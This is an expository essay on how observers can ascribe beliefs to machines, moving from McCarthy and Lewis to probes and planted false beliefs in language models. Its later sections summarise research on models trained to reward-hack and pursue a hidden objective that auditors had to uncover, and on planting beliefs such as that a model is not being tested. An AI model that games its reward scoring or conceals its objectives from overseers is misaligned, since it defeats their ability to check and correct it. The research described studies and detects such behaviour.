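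An obvious reply is that such a reading ignores the robot's sensors. Putnam anticipated this and thought that a theory of how causes fix reference would just add more sentences, which we could reinterpret like the rest. David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the theory requires the words to have the right causes, not a sentence about causes to be true. For example, the wire from the rain sensor connects the robot's symbol with rain whether or not the robot stores any sentences about wires.

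Lewis's solution was that some things are better candidates for meaning than others. He called a few properties natural, such as having a certain mass, because they mark real similarities between things. Other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions are in terms of the natural ones. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances how well it fits our use of the words against how natural their referents are. The relation at* fits our use as well as *at* does, but it is much less natural because we have to define it by swapping a car and an airport.

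The philosopher Robert Williams objected to this in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007). Any consistent theory has a model in the whole numbers, and definitions in arithmetic are often short, whereas a definition of "parcel" in terms of basic physics would be very long. So Lewis's standard might favour interpreting the robot's sentences as being about numbers.

Adding the requirement about causes excludes that reading, because rain sets off the sensor and numbers don't. But when two readings are close, the more natural one can still be one the designer didn't intend. "Water is falling from above" is arguably more natural than "It is raining", which has to exclude sprinklers. If use doesn't settle which of them the sensor's sentence means, Lewis's standard may favour the first.

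### Working back from actions to beliefs

Brafman and Tennenholtz developed the closest formal version of McCarthy's proposal. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they asked what connects a system's beliefs with its program or hardware, and when we can treat something as having beliefs at all.

In their model, each internal state of an agent has its own set of situations that the agent finds plausible. The agent also has a utility function, which scores every possible future, and a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The rule might be *maximin*, which selects the action whose worst plausible outcome is best, or it might select the action with the best average outcome. The observer supplies the utility function and the rule, assumes that the agent always follows the rule, and looks for sets of plausible situations that would have led to the actions he saw.

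In Brafman and Tennenholtz's example of the robot looking for a can, each outcome scores 30 minus the number of metres travelled. Suppose the robot thinks the can is at A or B. Going to A first, about 11 metres away, scores 19 if the can is there, but only 15 if the robot has to go on to B. If it heads for a point between the two, from which it could see both, it travels about 12 metres in either case and scores about 18. A robot using maximin takes this path because its worst outcome is better, and this justifies the observer in inferring the robot's beliefs from its path.

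Some actions have no such explanation. Suppose the man with the umbrella also owns a broken one, worth 7 to him in rain and 5 in dry weather. If he takes it, no belief about the weather explains why, since the good umbrella is worth more in both cases, 8 in rain and 6 in dry weather. Either the observer was wrong about the man's values, or the man doesn't choose as the model assumes. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, give two axioms that characterise the choices maximin can represent.

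When an explanation exists, it may not be the only one. On the original values, a man who uses maximin will carry his umbrella if he finds only rain plausible. He will do the same if he finds both rain and dry weather plausible, because the worst outcome of carrying it is then 6 and the worst outcome of leaving it is 0. The observer can't tell which he believes. But if the man leaves the umbrella at home, he must have ruled out rain.

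Brafman and Tennenholtz select what they call the most general ascription, the one that makes the fewest assumptions. For the man who carries his umbrella, it is the ascription on which he finds both kinds of weather plausible. McCarthy's intersection rule gives the same result, since one of the two good ascriptions lacks the belief that it will rain. The rule also works better here than it did for the delivery robot. With maximin, an action that is best for each of two sets of plausible situations is also best for the two sets combined, because the worst outcome in the combined set is the worst outcome in one of them. So the combined set is itself a good ascription, and on it the man has exactly the beliefs that the other two share.

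This depends on the scores and the rule the observer supplied. Suppose leaving the umbrella at home in dry weather scores 16 instead of 10, and the man leaves it at home. If he uses maximin, he must be sure that it won't rain. If he goes by the average, leaving it scores 8 and carrying it scores 7, so he may think rain is just as plausible as dry weather. An observer who doesn't know which rule the man uses can't tell whether he is sure it will stay dry or is willing to risk getting wet.

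Requiring the beliefs to change in an orderly way rules out surprisingly little. Brafman and Tennenholtz call beliefs *admissible* if the agent responds to new information by dropping the situations it rules out and keeping the others. If the information rules out all of them, the agent may start again with any beliefs that fit the information. For agents that remember everything, admissible beliefs always come from a single ranking of the possible starting situations. At each moment, the agent considers the highest-ranked remaining situations plausible.

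Brafman and Tennenholtz state that, under some further assumptions, if we can ascribe beliefs to an agent at the beginning and at each fresh start, we can ascribe admissible beliefs to it throughout. Roughly, an agent that has already chosen the best plan for every situation it finds plausible has no reason to abandon the plan when it learns something the plan allowed for. McGregor and colleagues found much the same for updating by Bayes' theorem.

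Brafman and Tennenholtz also identify agents that we can legitimately model as having admissible beliefs even if their actual beliefs are not admissible. An observer could then approve beliefs that differ from the ones the designer built in, which is a mild form of what McCarthy feared. This difference does no harm if the observer only wants to predict the agent's actions, but it could mislead someone looking for a fault in how the agent updates its beliefs.

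Alechina and Logan (2010), in *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, study agents that ascribe beliefs and rules of inference to each other. They show that when the agents have limited memory and computing power, as real programs do, no amount of time guarantees a correct ascription. They assume that there are facts about what each agent believes, so their result concerns what one agent can find out about another and doesn't show that two ascriptions can be equally correct.

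### A preference for short explanations

McCarthy could still hope that simplicity would decide between the remaining ascriptions. The cryptogram argument requires a short interpretation, and an interpretation that makes the robot's goals depend on the weather in odd ways is presumably longer than the one the designer had in mind.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that this hope can fail for preferences. They explain an agent's behaviour by combining a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, with a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner need not be rational, since people's planning isn't. An observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation looks for the simplest pair that produces this behaviour.

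Suppose the delivery robot's behaviour is to take the covered walkway if its sensor is wet and the open path otherwise. The designer would say that it wants to deliver parcels quickly and avoid wet paths, and plans its route accordingly. But we can also explain its behaviour in three degenerate ways:

- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these routes whatever it wants.
- It wants to take exactly these routes, and its planner gives it whatever it wants.
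- It wants to avoid taking exactly these routes, and its planner always does the opposite of what it wants.

The proof uses Kolmogorov's measure of simplicity. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour also describes it, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each degenerate pair consists of that shortest description and a few extra lines. So no pair, including the true one, can be much simpler than the degenerate ones, and the true one may well be more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs further assumptions about what the agent wants or how it goes wrong.

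We can run the same argument for beliefs if we divide the explanation into beliefs, goals and a procedure for acting on them. In one of the simplest explanations, the robot again has no beliefs and its procedure doesn't use any. In another, the robot believes the opposite of everything its designer intended, but its procedure starts by reversing all its beliefs. The reversal adds only a line or two, so this explanation is hardly longer than the designer's.

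McCarthy's definition limits which procedures an observer can choose, because it requires the machine to do what it believes will achieve its goals. This excludes both of these explanations, but not one in which the robot wants to go the right way and has a single belief, which is "The covered walkway is the way to go" when the sensor is wet and "The open path is the way to go" when it is dry. The robot acts rationally on this belief, and the explanation is about as short as a description of the behaviour. McCarthy's requirement that new beliefs come from old ones, from messages or from observation counts against this explanation, which doesn't show how getting wet teaches the robot which way to go.

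Beliefs also differ from preferences in that we can check them against the world. The robot usually stores "It is raining" when it is raining, so an observer guided by charity would ascribe that belief and not its opposite. We can't check in the same way whether the robot is right to want to avoid wet paths. This makes Armstrong and Mindermann's result less damaging for beliefs than for preferences, though charity is itself one of the further assumptions they say an observer needs.

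The proof also establishes little about very small programs. The length of the "few extra lines" depends on the programming language we use to measure it, and in a program as short as the delivery robot's, they could be longer than all the rest. They hardly matter in a long program, so simplicity alone does least to separate the true explanation from the degenerate ones when the machine is complex, which is where McCarthy was most confident. His cryptogram argument survives only because he required the decoded message to make sense as well as the key to be short, and a machine that wants exactly whatever it does makes very little sense.

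### Letting the observer choose the goals

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind assume that an agent acts on a model of the world, and ask how well an observer can infer its beliefs and predict what it will do in new situations. They derive bounds on its behaviour in new environments, which they present as a theoretical limit on predicting such agents from behavioural data alone. Two models can therefore fit everything an agent has done so far and still give different predictions about what it will do elsewhere. The difficulty is like the one with Moore's sealed box, except that here the observer knows something about the kind of machine inside.

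An experimenter who chooses the agent's goals can learn more. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers an agent's model of its surroundings with a bounded error. The algorithm works if the agent's behaviour is highly consistent with its beliefs over a wide range of goals, even if the agent does not act on them perfectly.

We offer the agent a choice between two ways of succeeding and see which it picks. Suppose we ask a more flexible delivery robot to make 100 trips along the open path in the rain. Before it starts, it has to commit either to slipping at most 20 times or to slipping more than 20 times. If it expects to slip on about 30% of trips, it will choose more than 20. If we then ask again with 40 in place of 20, it will choose at most 40. We can learn roughly how likely it thinks a slip is by finding the number at which it switches.

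These choices are much like Savage's bets, and they make it much harder to offset a change in the ascribed beliefs with a change in the ascribed goals. The experimenter decides what counts as success, so he doesn't have to guess how much the robot cares about slipping. Anyone defending a different belief would have to say that the robot systematically misunderstands all of these goals. That is still possible, for example through a permutation.

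The method doesn't apply to the original delivery robot, which has one goal and can't accept another. It shows what an agent expects to follow from its actions, but doesn't recover the sentences its designer built in. It would give the same results for the two robots that stored the destinations of a hundred parcels in different forms.

### Opening the machine

Most of these results assume that the observer can't see inside the machine or makes no use of what he sees. But McCarthy's designer has the complete listing, so he can see whether the program contains a counter that will change its behaviour after 1,000 steps, and the limit set by Moore's theorem doesn't apply to him.

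Whether he can also rule out the trade between beliefs and goals depends on how the program works. Suppose two programs decide whether to carry an umbrella. The first stores a 0.5 chance of rain and a 0.5 chance of dry weather. It keeps the values 8, 6, 0 and 10 in a separate table and multiplies them by the chances. When a forecast arrives, only the chances change. To read this program as believing that rain is 20% likely, we would have to say that 0.5 stands for 20% in one place and 80% in the other. We would also have to put the values for rain and the values for dry weather on different scales. Unlike the ordinary reading, this one breaks the rule that a symbol should mean the same thing wherever the program uses it.

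The second program stores only the four products, 4 and 3 for carrying the umbrella and 0 and 5 for leaving it. It adds each pair, gets 7 and 5, and carries the umbrella. The 4 could be 50% of 8 or 20% of 20, and nothing in the program favours either. The program can also adjust to a forecast without storing a chance of rain. If forecasts are right 80% of the time and one predicts rain, it multiplies the numbers for rain (4 and 0) by 0.8 and those for dry weather (3 and 5) by 0.2. The totals become 3.8 and 1, which are in the same proportion as 7.6 and 2 on the first reading of the man. An engineer could inspect every line of this program without being able to rule out either reading. He might know that the programmer began with a 50% chance of rain, but the program no longer contains that number.

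Inspection likewise counts against the degenerate explanations only for some designs. If a robot stores its beliefs and goals as separate sentences and searches through both to choose a route, the designer can delete a sentence and see whether the route changes as his ascription predicts. The explanation that the robot wants only to take exactly the routes it takes doesn't predict these changes. But if the designer has wired the sensor directly to the steering, there are no separate parts to test. We could still ascribe a few beliefs to the robot, as McCarthy did with the thermostat, but a detailed list would be hard to defend against a rival.

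In every program, there are some alternative sets of beliefs that behaviour, rationality and simplicity cannot rule out. Permuted readings remain because they preserve every connection between the symbols. An observer can reject them only by appealing to causes, naturalness or the designer's intention, but they don't change which beliefs are false. Close alternatives such as "wet" and "slippery" also remain, unless someone adds a sensor or a routine that treats them differently. These can matter to someone repairing the program, but they are far from the "entirely different set of beliefs" that would have embarrassed McCarthy.

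The beliefs of a program like the Advice Taker are therefore easier to single out, because its designer gave it separate sentences for facts and goals, and it uses the same symbols in many of them. A program that had learned from examples when to carry an umbrella could resemble either of the two umbrella programs, and the people who trained it might not know which.

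## Can tests recover beliefs that were planted in a language model?

A large language model is a program that learns from examples to estimate which word is likely to come next in a piece of text. Programmers decide the general form of the calculation, but its results depend on billions of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly giving the model the beginning of a passage, comparing its estimate with the actual next word, and adjusting the weights slightly. After training on enough text, the model can produce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", although nobody stored a sentence about Paris in it.

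A language model therefore has no built-in sentences for McCarthy's definition to pick out. The nearest counterpart is a *planted belief*, a claim that researchers train or edit into a model so that they can test whether the model believes it. Like McCarthy's designer, the researchers know which belief they intended, but they can't find it by printing out the model's memory. They usually choose a false claim, such as a wrong temperature for baking a cake, because a model that repeats it probably learned it from them, whereas it could have learned the right temperature anywhere. They also plant only a few claims in a model that already seems to believe a great many things, so they are testing only a few columns of McCarthy's table of states and sentences.

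### A test that any set of answers can pass

Some researchers have tried to read the beliefs a model already has from its internal activity. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small separate program that uses some of these activations to predict something, such as whether the model represents the sentence as true. Researchers usually train a probe on sentences they have labelled true or false, but it may learn what the researchers think is true, which isn't always what the model believes.

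In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains the probe without labels. They expected a model's beliefs to obey the laws of probability, and thought few other features of its activations would. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examined both their reasoning and their results.

The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe gives each text a number between 0 and 1, which we can write as p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training looks for the probe with the lowest total, over all the questions, of

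[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first square is small if the two numbers add up to about one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second square is small if one of the numbers is near zero, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 for every statement. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 for the question about cats scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can pass this test perfectly. Suppose we divide them by whether they contain the letter z. For every question with a z, the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", and for the rest it does the reverse. The two numbers always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the total is 0, the best possible, whatever the correct answers are. Twenty questions can be divided this way in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million, and all of them score 0.

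Their second theorem covers probes that are less certain. Any probe can be altered to give the opposite answer on whichever questions you choose, by replacing both numbers for each of those questions with one minus the number. If the two numbers added up to 1.1 before, they now add up to 0.9, which is just as far from 1, so the first square stays the same. The second square can change, but only because the original formula favours low numbers. Once Farquhar and colleagues corrected this, the altered probe scored exactly as well as the original.

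This is an exact version of McCarthy's embarrassment, since an entirely different set of beliefs satisfies the condition just as well. However, this is only one condition, and the theorems show only that such probes exist. Burns and colleagues used simple probes based on weighted sums of the activations, which can't express every division of the questions, so only an experiment could show what these probes would find.

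Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes could tell if a film review was positive. Their largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. On ordinary prompts, the probes were mostly right. The experimenters then added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, and the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, now sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but it was no longer the most prominent information in them.

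Two other experiments used the opinions of a character called Alice, which are closer to a rival set of beliefs than the word "banana" is. In one, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated what she thought of each one. The probes learned to predict her opinion, whatever the review said. In the other, the experimenters never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. They gave examples in which she sorted texts by topic and always got it wrong when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. When a new text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics.

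Alice's opinions are much closer to McCarthy's worry, because a person's opinions can be about as consistent as the model's own. Representing what different people believe also helps a model predict text from the internet, so a model may contain many such sets of opinions. Farquhar and colleagues were cautious even here, because a probe that seemed to predict Alice's stated opinion might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice in the prompt.

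The experiments are dated. They used Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and later studies of planted beliefs that used probes trained them on labelled sentences. But the proof doesn't depend on the model, so it would apply to any newer one. The experiments also suggest that the consistency condition contributed little, since a standard statistical method without it gave much the same answers.

### Four standards for a belief

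Labels alone don't solve the problem. The computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", with good results. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

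*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether something inside a model is a belief. Like McCarthy's preferences, the standards are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why the usual methods for measuring people's beliefs don't work well here. Savage's method relies on bets. We can offer a language model a bet, but it can't receive the money and may not care about it. But we can see and change every number inside the model, which we can't do with a person.

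| Herrmann and Levinstein's standard | What it requires | Nearest of McCarthy's criteria | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Most beliefs are true on subjects where we expect the model to be right | Beliefs that come from observation | McCarthy accepts an ascription with many false beliefs |
| Coherence | Beliefs are roughly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to sentences built with "and" or "not" | Consistency; obvious consequences | McCarthy has no test for rewording |
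| Uniformity | One method reads the model's beliefs on every subject | Preference for a rule that covers a family of machines | McCarthy compares machines, not subjects within one machine |
| Use | The model uses the representation to decide what to write | Actions that serve the machine's goals | McCarthy does not require a separate item inside the machine |
| None: they leave this open | | Reasonable change over time | The model's weights usually stay fixed after training |
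| None | | Truthful messages; introspective beliefs; economy | Herrmann and Levinstein want to be able to detect a model that says what it doesn't believe |

The accuracy standard is a version of Davidson's principle of charity. The practical reason for it is that language models perform well, and true beliefs would help to explain why. The standard applies only to settled, obvious matters, so it doesn't rule out false beliefs. Researchers can check a probe on these matters and then use it to look for a false belief elsewhere.

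McCarthy's cryptogram argument needed a rule against interpreting the same symbol differently from one case to the next, and the uniformity requirement supplies much of it. It is unclear whether models meet this requirement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false sentences about cities changed when the sentences contained "not", which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against a single representation of truth.

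They illustrate use with an example about an umbrella. We ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and it chooses the umbrella. We then alter its activations so that it appears to represent "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, we have some evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. This is much like covering up a sentence on the screen in Stich's test, or deleting one from the delivery robot's memory.

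Together, the standards rule out crude alternatives to truth as the feature a probe detects. A probe that sorts prompts by "Banana" and "Shed" is not accurate about anything else, and changing what it detects shouldn't affect what the model says about a film. Subtler alternatives are harder to rule out. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can check accuracy only on claims whose truth is well settled, and on those claims "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "true and believed by most Westerners". A model trained on the internet could well use one of these features when it writes. To find out, we would need claims on which these features differ, and we often don't know whether such claims are true.

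### Forty thousand documents about cakes

A planted belief partly avoids this problem because the researchers choose a false claim that hardly anyone believes. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) planted such claims by finetuning models (giving finished models further training) on invented documents.

The researchers began with a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, such as one where bakers preheat the oven to 450°F and put frozen butter in the batter. The usual advice is 350°F and butter at room temperature. A language model listed the kinds of document that might mention these details, came up with specific documents of each kind, wrote them, and revised them to be more realistic. The researchers then trained another model, usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 40,000 of these documents as if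 they were ordinary web text. The documents don't tell the model how to answer questions, so a model that later recommends 450°F to a user has applied what it read to a new situation.

Wang and colleagues defined belief loosely as behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts, the sort of behavioural definition that McCarthy rejected. They used four tests. In the first three, the model answered multiple-choice questions about the planted claim, chose between the planted and the true version, and answered open questions, with a second model judging the open answers. In the hardest test, the model being tested was given full descriptions of both versions and had to reason about which was more likely to be true.

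Planting worked for false versions of recent events, whether or not the model's training data covered them. For example, the researchers planted the claim that Saudi Arabia was one of twelve countries bidding for the 2034 World Cup, when it was the only bidder. Planting didn't work reliably for the most egregious claims, such as a cubic law of gravity or the idea that the results of calculations depend on where you are. On the hardest test, scores fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

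A high score doesn't always mean that the planting worked. The researchers had picked surprising events from after the training data ended, so a model sometimes preferred the false version even before the planting. They also left out many open questions about recent events because the models declined to answer about 50% of the time before finetuning and about 20% after it.

Doubling the distance between two objects reduces the gravity between them to a quarter, but under the cubic law it would fall to an eighth. The finetuned Haiku used the cubic law when the researchers gave it a physics problem, but when they showed it both laws and asked which was true, it correctly chose the ordinary one.

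The model may believe the cubic law when it solves problems and stop believing it when it compares that law with the ordinary one. Or it may believe the ordinary law throughout and treat the physics problem as if it came from a textbook with different rules. The first description fits poorly with McCarthy's criterion that beliefs should change for a reason, while the second requires us to ascribe an extra belief about what the problem calls for. Wang and colleagues took the result as a reason to also examine the model's internals, since a probe might depend less on how they framed the question.

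### Which claims survived harder tests

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) extended this into a measure of what they called belief depth. They tested whether a model uses a planted claim in related tasks (*generality*), keeps to it when challenged (*robustness*), and represents it internally like things it learned in the ordinary way. They planted 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods of planting them.

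The simplest way to plant a claim was to state it in the prompt. For each claim, the researchers wrote 20 prompts, making them as convincing as possible, and kept the best one. The second method edited the weights directly, changing how the model completes a sentence such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is". The third was finetuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

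Direct editing did poorly overall, often changing one consequence of a claim without changing the others. The other two methods did well on generality. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F, a model would use that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, drew up safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimated how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

The experimenters tested how well the planted claim held up when the model was challenged. They told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false, and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. They also had it look for errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up. The finetuned models mostly kept to it, and some argued back with supporting details from the invented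 world. Extra time to think made little difference. A finetuned Qwen3-32B, a model made by Alibaba, noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on the planted figure of 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the planted claims. In a much stricter test, they planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the same method for both. The test also included 20 claims they had not planted. They trained probes specifically to find the false claims, each time leaving out one subject and testing the probe on it. Because some planted claims were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic documents. The results for finetuning depended heavily on how plausible a claim was.

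| Kind of claim | Example | Generality and robustness | Ordinary truth probe | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Passed | Passed | All passed |
| Event covered by the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Passed | Passed | 3 of 5 passed |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly passed | Mostly passed | Failed |
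| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weaker, and often gave way when challenged | Weaker | Failed |

The tests don't always agree. Claims that appeared only in a prompt mostly passed the ordinary truth probe, but the model often abandoned them in a debate. Perhaps the probe can't distinguish believing a claim from going along with it, or perhaps the model believed the claims until someone objected, as people do when they trust what they have just read. Robustness differs from belief, since people sometimes give up true beliefs under pressure or defend claims they privately doubt.

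Failing the strict probe is also hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues stress that a model may represent a claim differently from ordinary facts without disbelieving it. They found that the probe relied partly on features connected with hypothetical situations and partly on features connected with how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. So the model might have stored the cubic law as a supposition instead of the belief the researchers intended, or it might have held that belief and also registered that the law was surprising.

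### What else changes when a belief is planted

McCarthy judged a set of beliefs as a whole. The researchers want the model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, to believe the consequences of this, and to keep its other beliefs unchanged. They can't check all of this by asking only about cakes.

The blog post *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes an experiment that used probes to measure related beliefs, which the planted claim should affect, and control beliefs, which it should not. In a model with three billion weights, the related beliefs changed as expected, but so did some of the control beliefs. A Llama 3 model with eight billion weights kept its control beliefs more reliably, but the planted claim didn't always affect related ones. The smaller model could therefore pass every direct test for the planted belief without having the full set of beliefs the experimenters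 intended.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found another side effect. Models finetuned on documents about a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, when tested on examples such as Hogwarts and a river the researchers had made up. A model may therefore have learned to accept New York as the capital of Canada by becoming less strict about what counts as real.

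They mainly wanted to avoid training a new model for every claim. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. Then they put a new claim in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences, the method worked almost as well as finetuning on documents about the particular claim, but the model abandoned the claim more easily when a user pushed back. Two other small models showed similar trends.

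In their tests, the original model often went along with a false claim in the tag but said the claim came from there, so much of the difference between 9% and 86% comes from whether the model names its source. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model directly for using the claim without mentioning the tag, which raised its scores on several tests. They warn that this training could teach the model not to mention the tag without making it believe the claim any more than before. Once trainers reward a model for passing a test of belief, passing is weaker evidence that the model believes anything. The delivery robot's designer doesn't have this problem, because checking the robot doesn't involve training it to pass.

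For this reason Sutradhar and Roger added a test that they hadn't used in training. It uses the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle of a model into words the model is inclined to produce. They measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. In the original model, many such words appeared when the tag contained a false claim. In the models they had trained, a false claim produced no more of these words than a true claim did. A model finetuned on documents about one false claim still showed these words for other false claims, but not for that one.

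This is fairly good evidence against one rival explanation, that the model thinks the claim is false and is playing along, but it doesn't cover every kind of claim. Researchers want to plant beliefs about a model's own situation, such as that nobody is testing it, to see how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. For claims like this, Sutradhar and Roger measured only behaviour, so they don't say the model believed them. The largest models they tested had 27 billion weights, and they expect more capable models to be harder to convince, though Slocum and colleagues had found that planting worked better in larger models within the range they tested.

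Other researchers adapted the same tests in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) to study a planted belief about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting flaws in how its trainers score it. They added a test of whether the model rated examples of its own reward hacking more favourably. The paper reports that planting the belief did not stop reward hacking from making the model misbehave in other ways. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of the work by Wang and colleagues, says the main problem is now measurement. It describes language models as having a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that we can easily check.

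That is close to McCarthy's view that belief is an approximate notion. But he expected the central cases to be clear, and a single claim about physics, such as the cubic law of gravity, can be a clear case of belief in one conversation but not in the next.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In these experiments, the testers know which belief they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tried the harder task of finding an unknown goal. They trained a model on documents that described invented flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that these programs give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of the flaws.

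Four teams tried to work out what was odd about the model, without knowing its hidden objective or how the trainers had produced it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. This fits the mathematical results on how much behaviour leaves undetermined, though one team's failure is weak evidence.

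The case also shows how an observer can choose between explanations that combine different beliefs and goals. If the model keeps adding chocolate to recipes, we could say that it wants high scores and believes chocolate will earn them, or simply that it wants chocolate in recipes. But the model also exploited some flaws that it had read about but that its trainers had never rewarded it for exploiting. The first explanation predicts this, whereas the second would need a new desire for each flaw.

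A team succeeded if it named the objective that the trainers had in mind. The organisers would have counted a different objective as a failure, even if it explained the model's behaviour equally well. That rule is sensible for a contest, but it means the contest tested only whether people could recover the designer's description, and not whether other descriptions were just as good.

### Testing for a rival

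Most tests of planted beliefs compare only two descriptions. Sutradhar and Roger's judge reads a description of a world where the planted claim is true and a description of the real world, then picks the one that the model's answer fits. Slocum and colleagues likewise asked their judge whether an answer was closer to the true version or the false one, and excluded ambiguous answers. If 90% of the remaining answers fit the planted claim, we know that it fits them much better than the truth does, but not how it compares with any other description.

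Suppose the finetuned model believes that commercial bakeries bake cakes at 450°F and that people at home should use 350°F, rather than that 450°F is right for cakes in general. It would still give the expected answers about safety rules in commercial kitchens and about what bakeries spend on maintenance. Its answer about the smart oven would probably differ from the expected one, since people have smart ovens at home. So the researchers' questions can rule out this alternative, but someone has to think of it first and see which answers count against it.

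Some of the tests target a particular rival explanation of the model's answers. When researchers tell a model to answer according to what it really believes, they are checking whether it is only repeating its training. They use the Jacobian lens to check whether the model is internally treating the claim as false. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added a rival feature to the prompts, and their probes picked out that feature.

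In "Propositional Interpretability in AI" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers described a more ambitious aim. He argued that researchers should try to explain what AI systems do in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. He called one central challenge "thought logging", keeping a record of all of a system's relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time. The beliefs in such a log would be much like the rows of McCarthy's table for the states that the system passes through. A planted belief lets us check a few entries. Two logs could both record that the model believes cakes should be baked at 450°F but differ in the beliefs they list about ovens, bakeries or the person asking.

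Researchers could look for such rival beliefs by planting them. They could train one model on documents saying that all cakes bake at 450°F and another on documents saying that only commercial bakeries use that temperature, then give both the same tests. If the second model also passed, the first model's pass would be only weak evidence that it had the belief its trainers intended.
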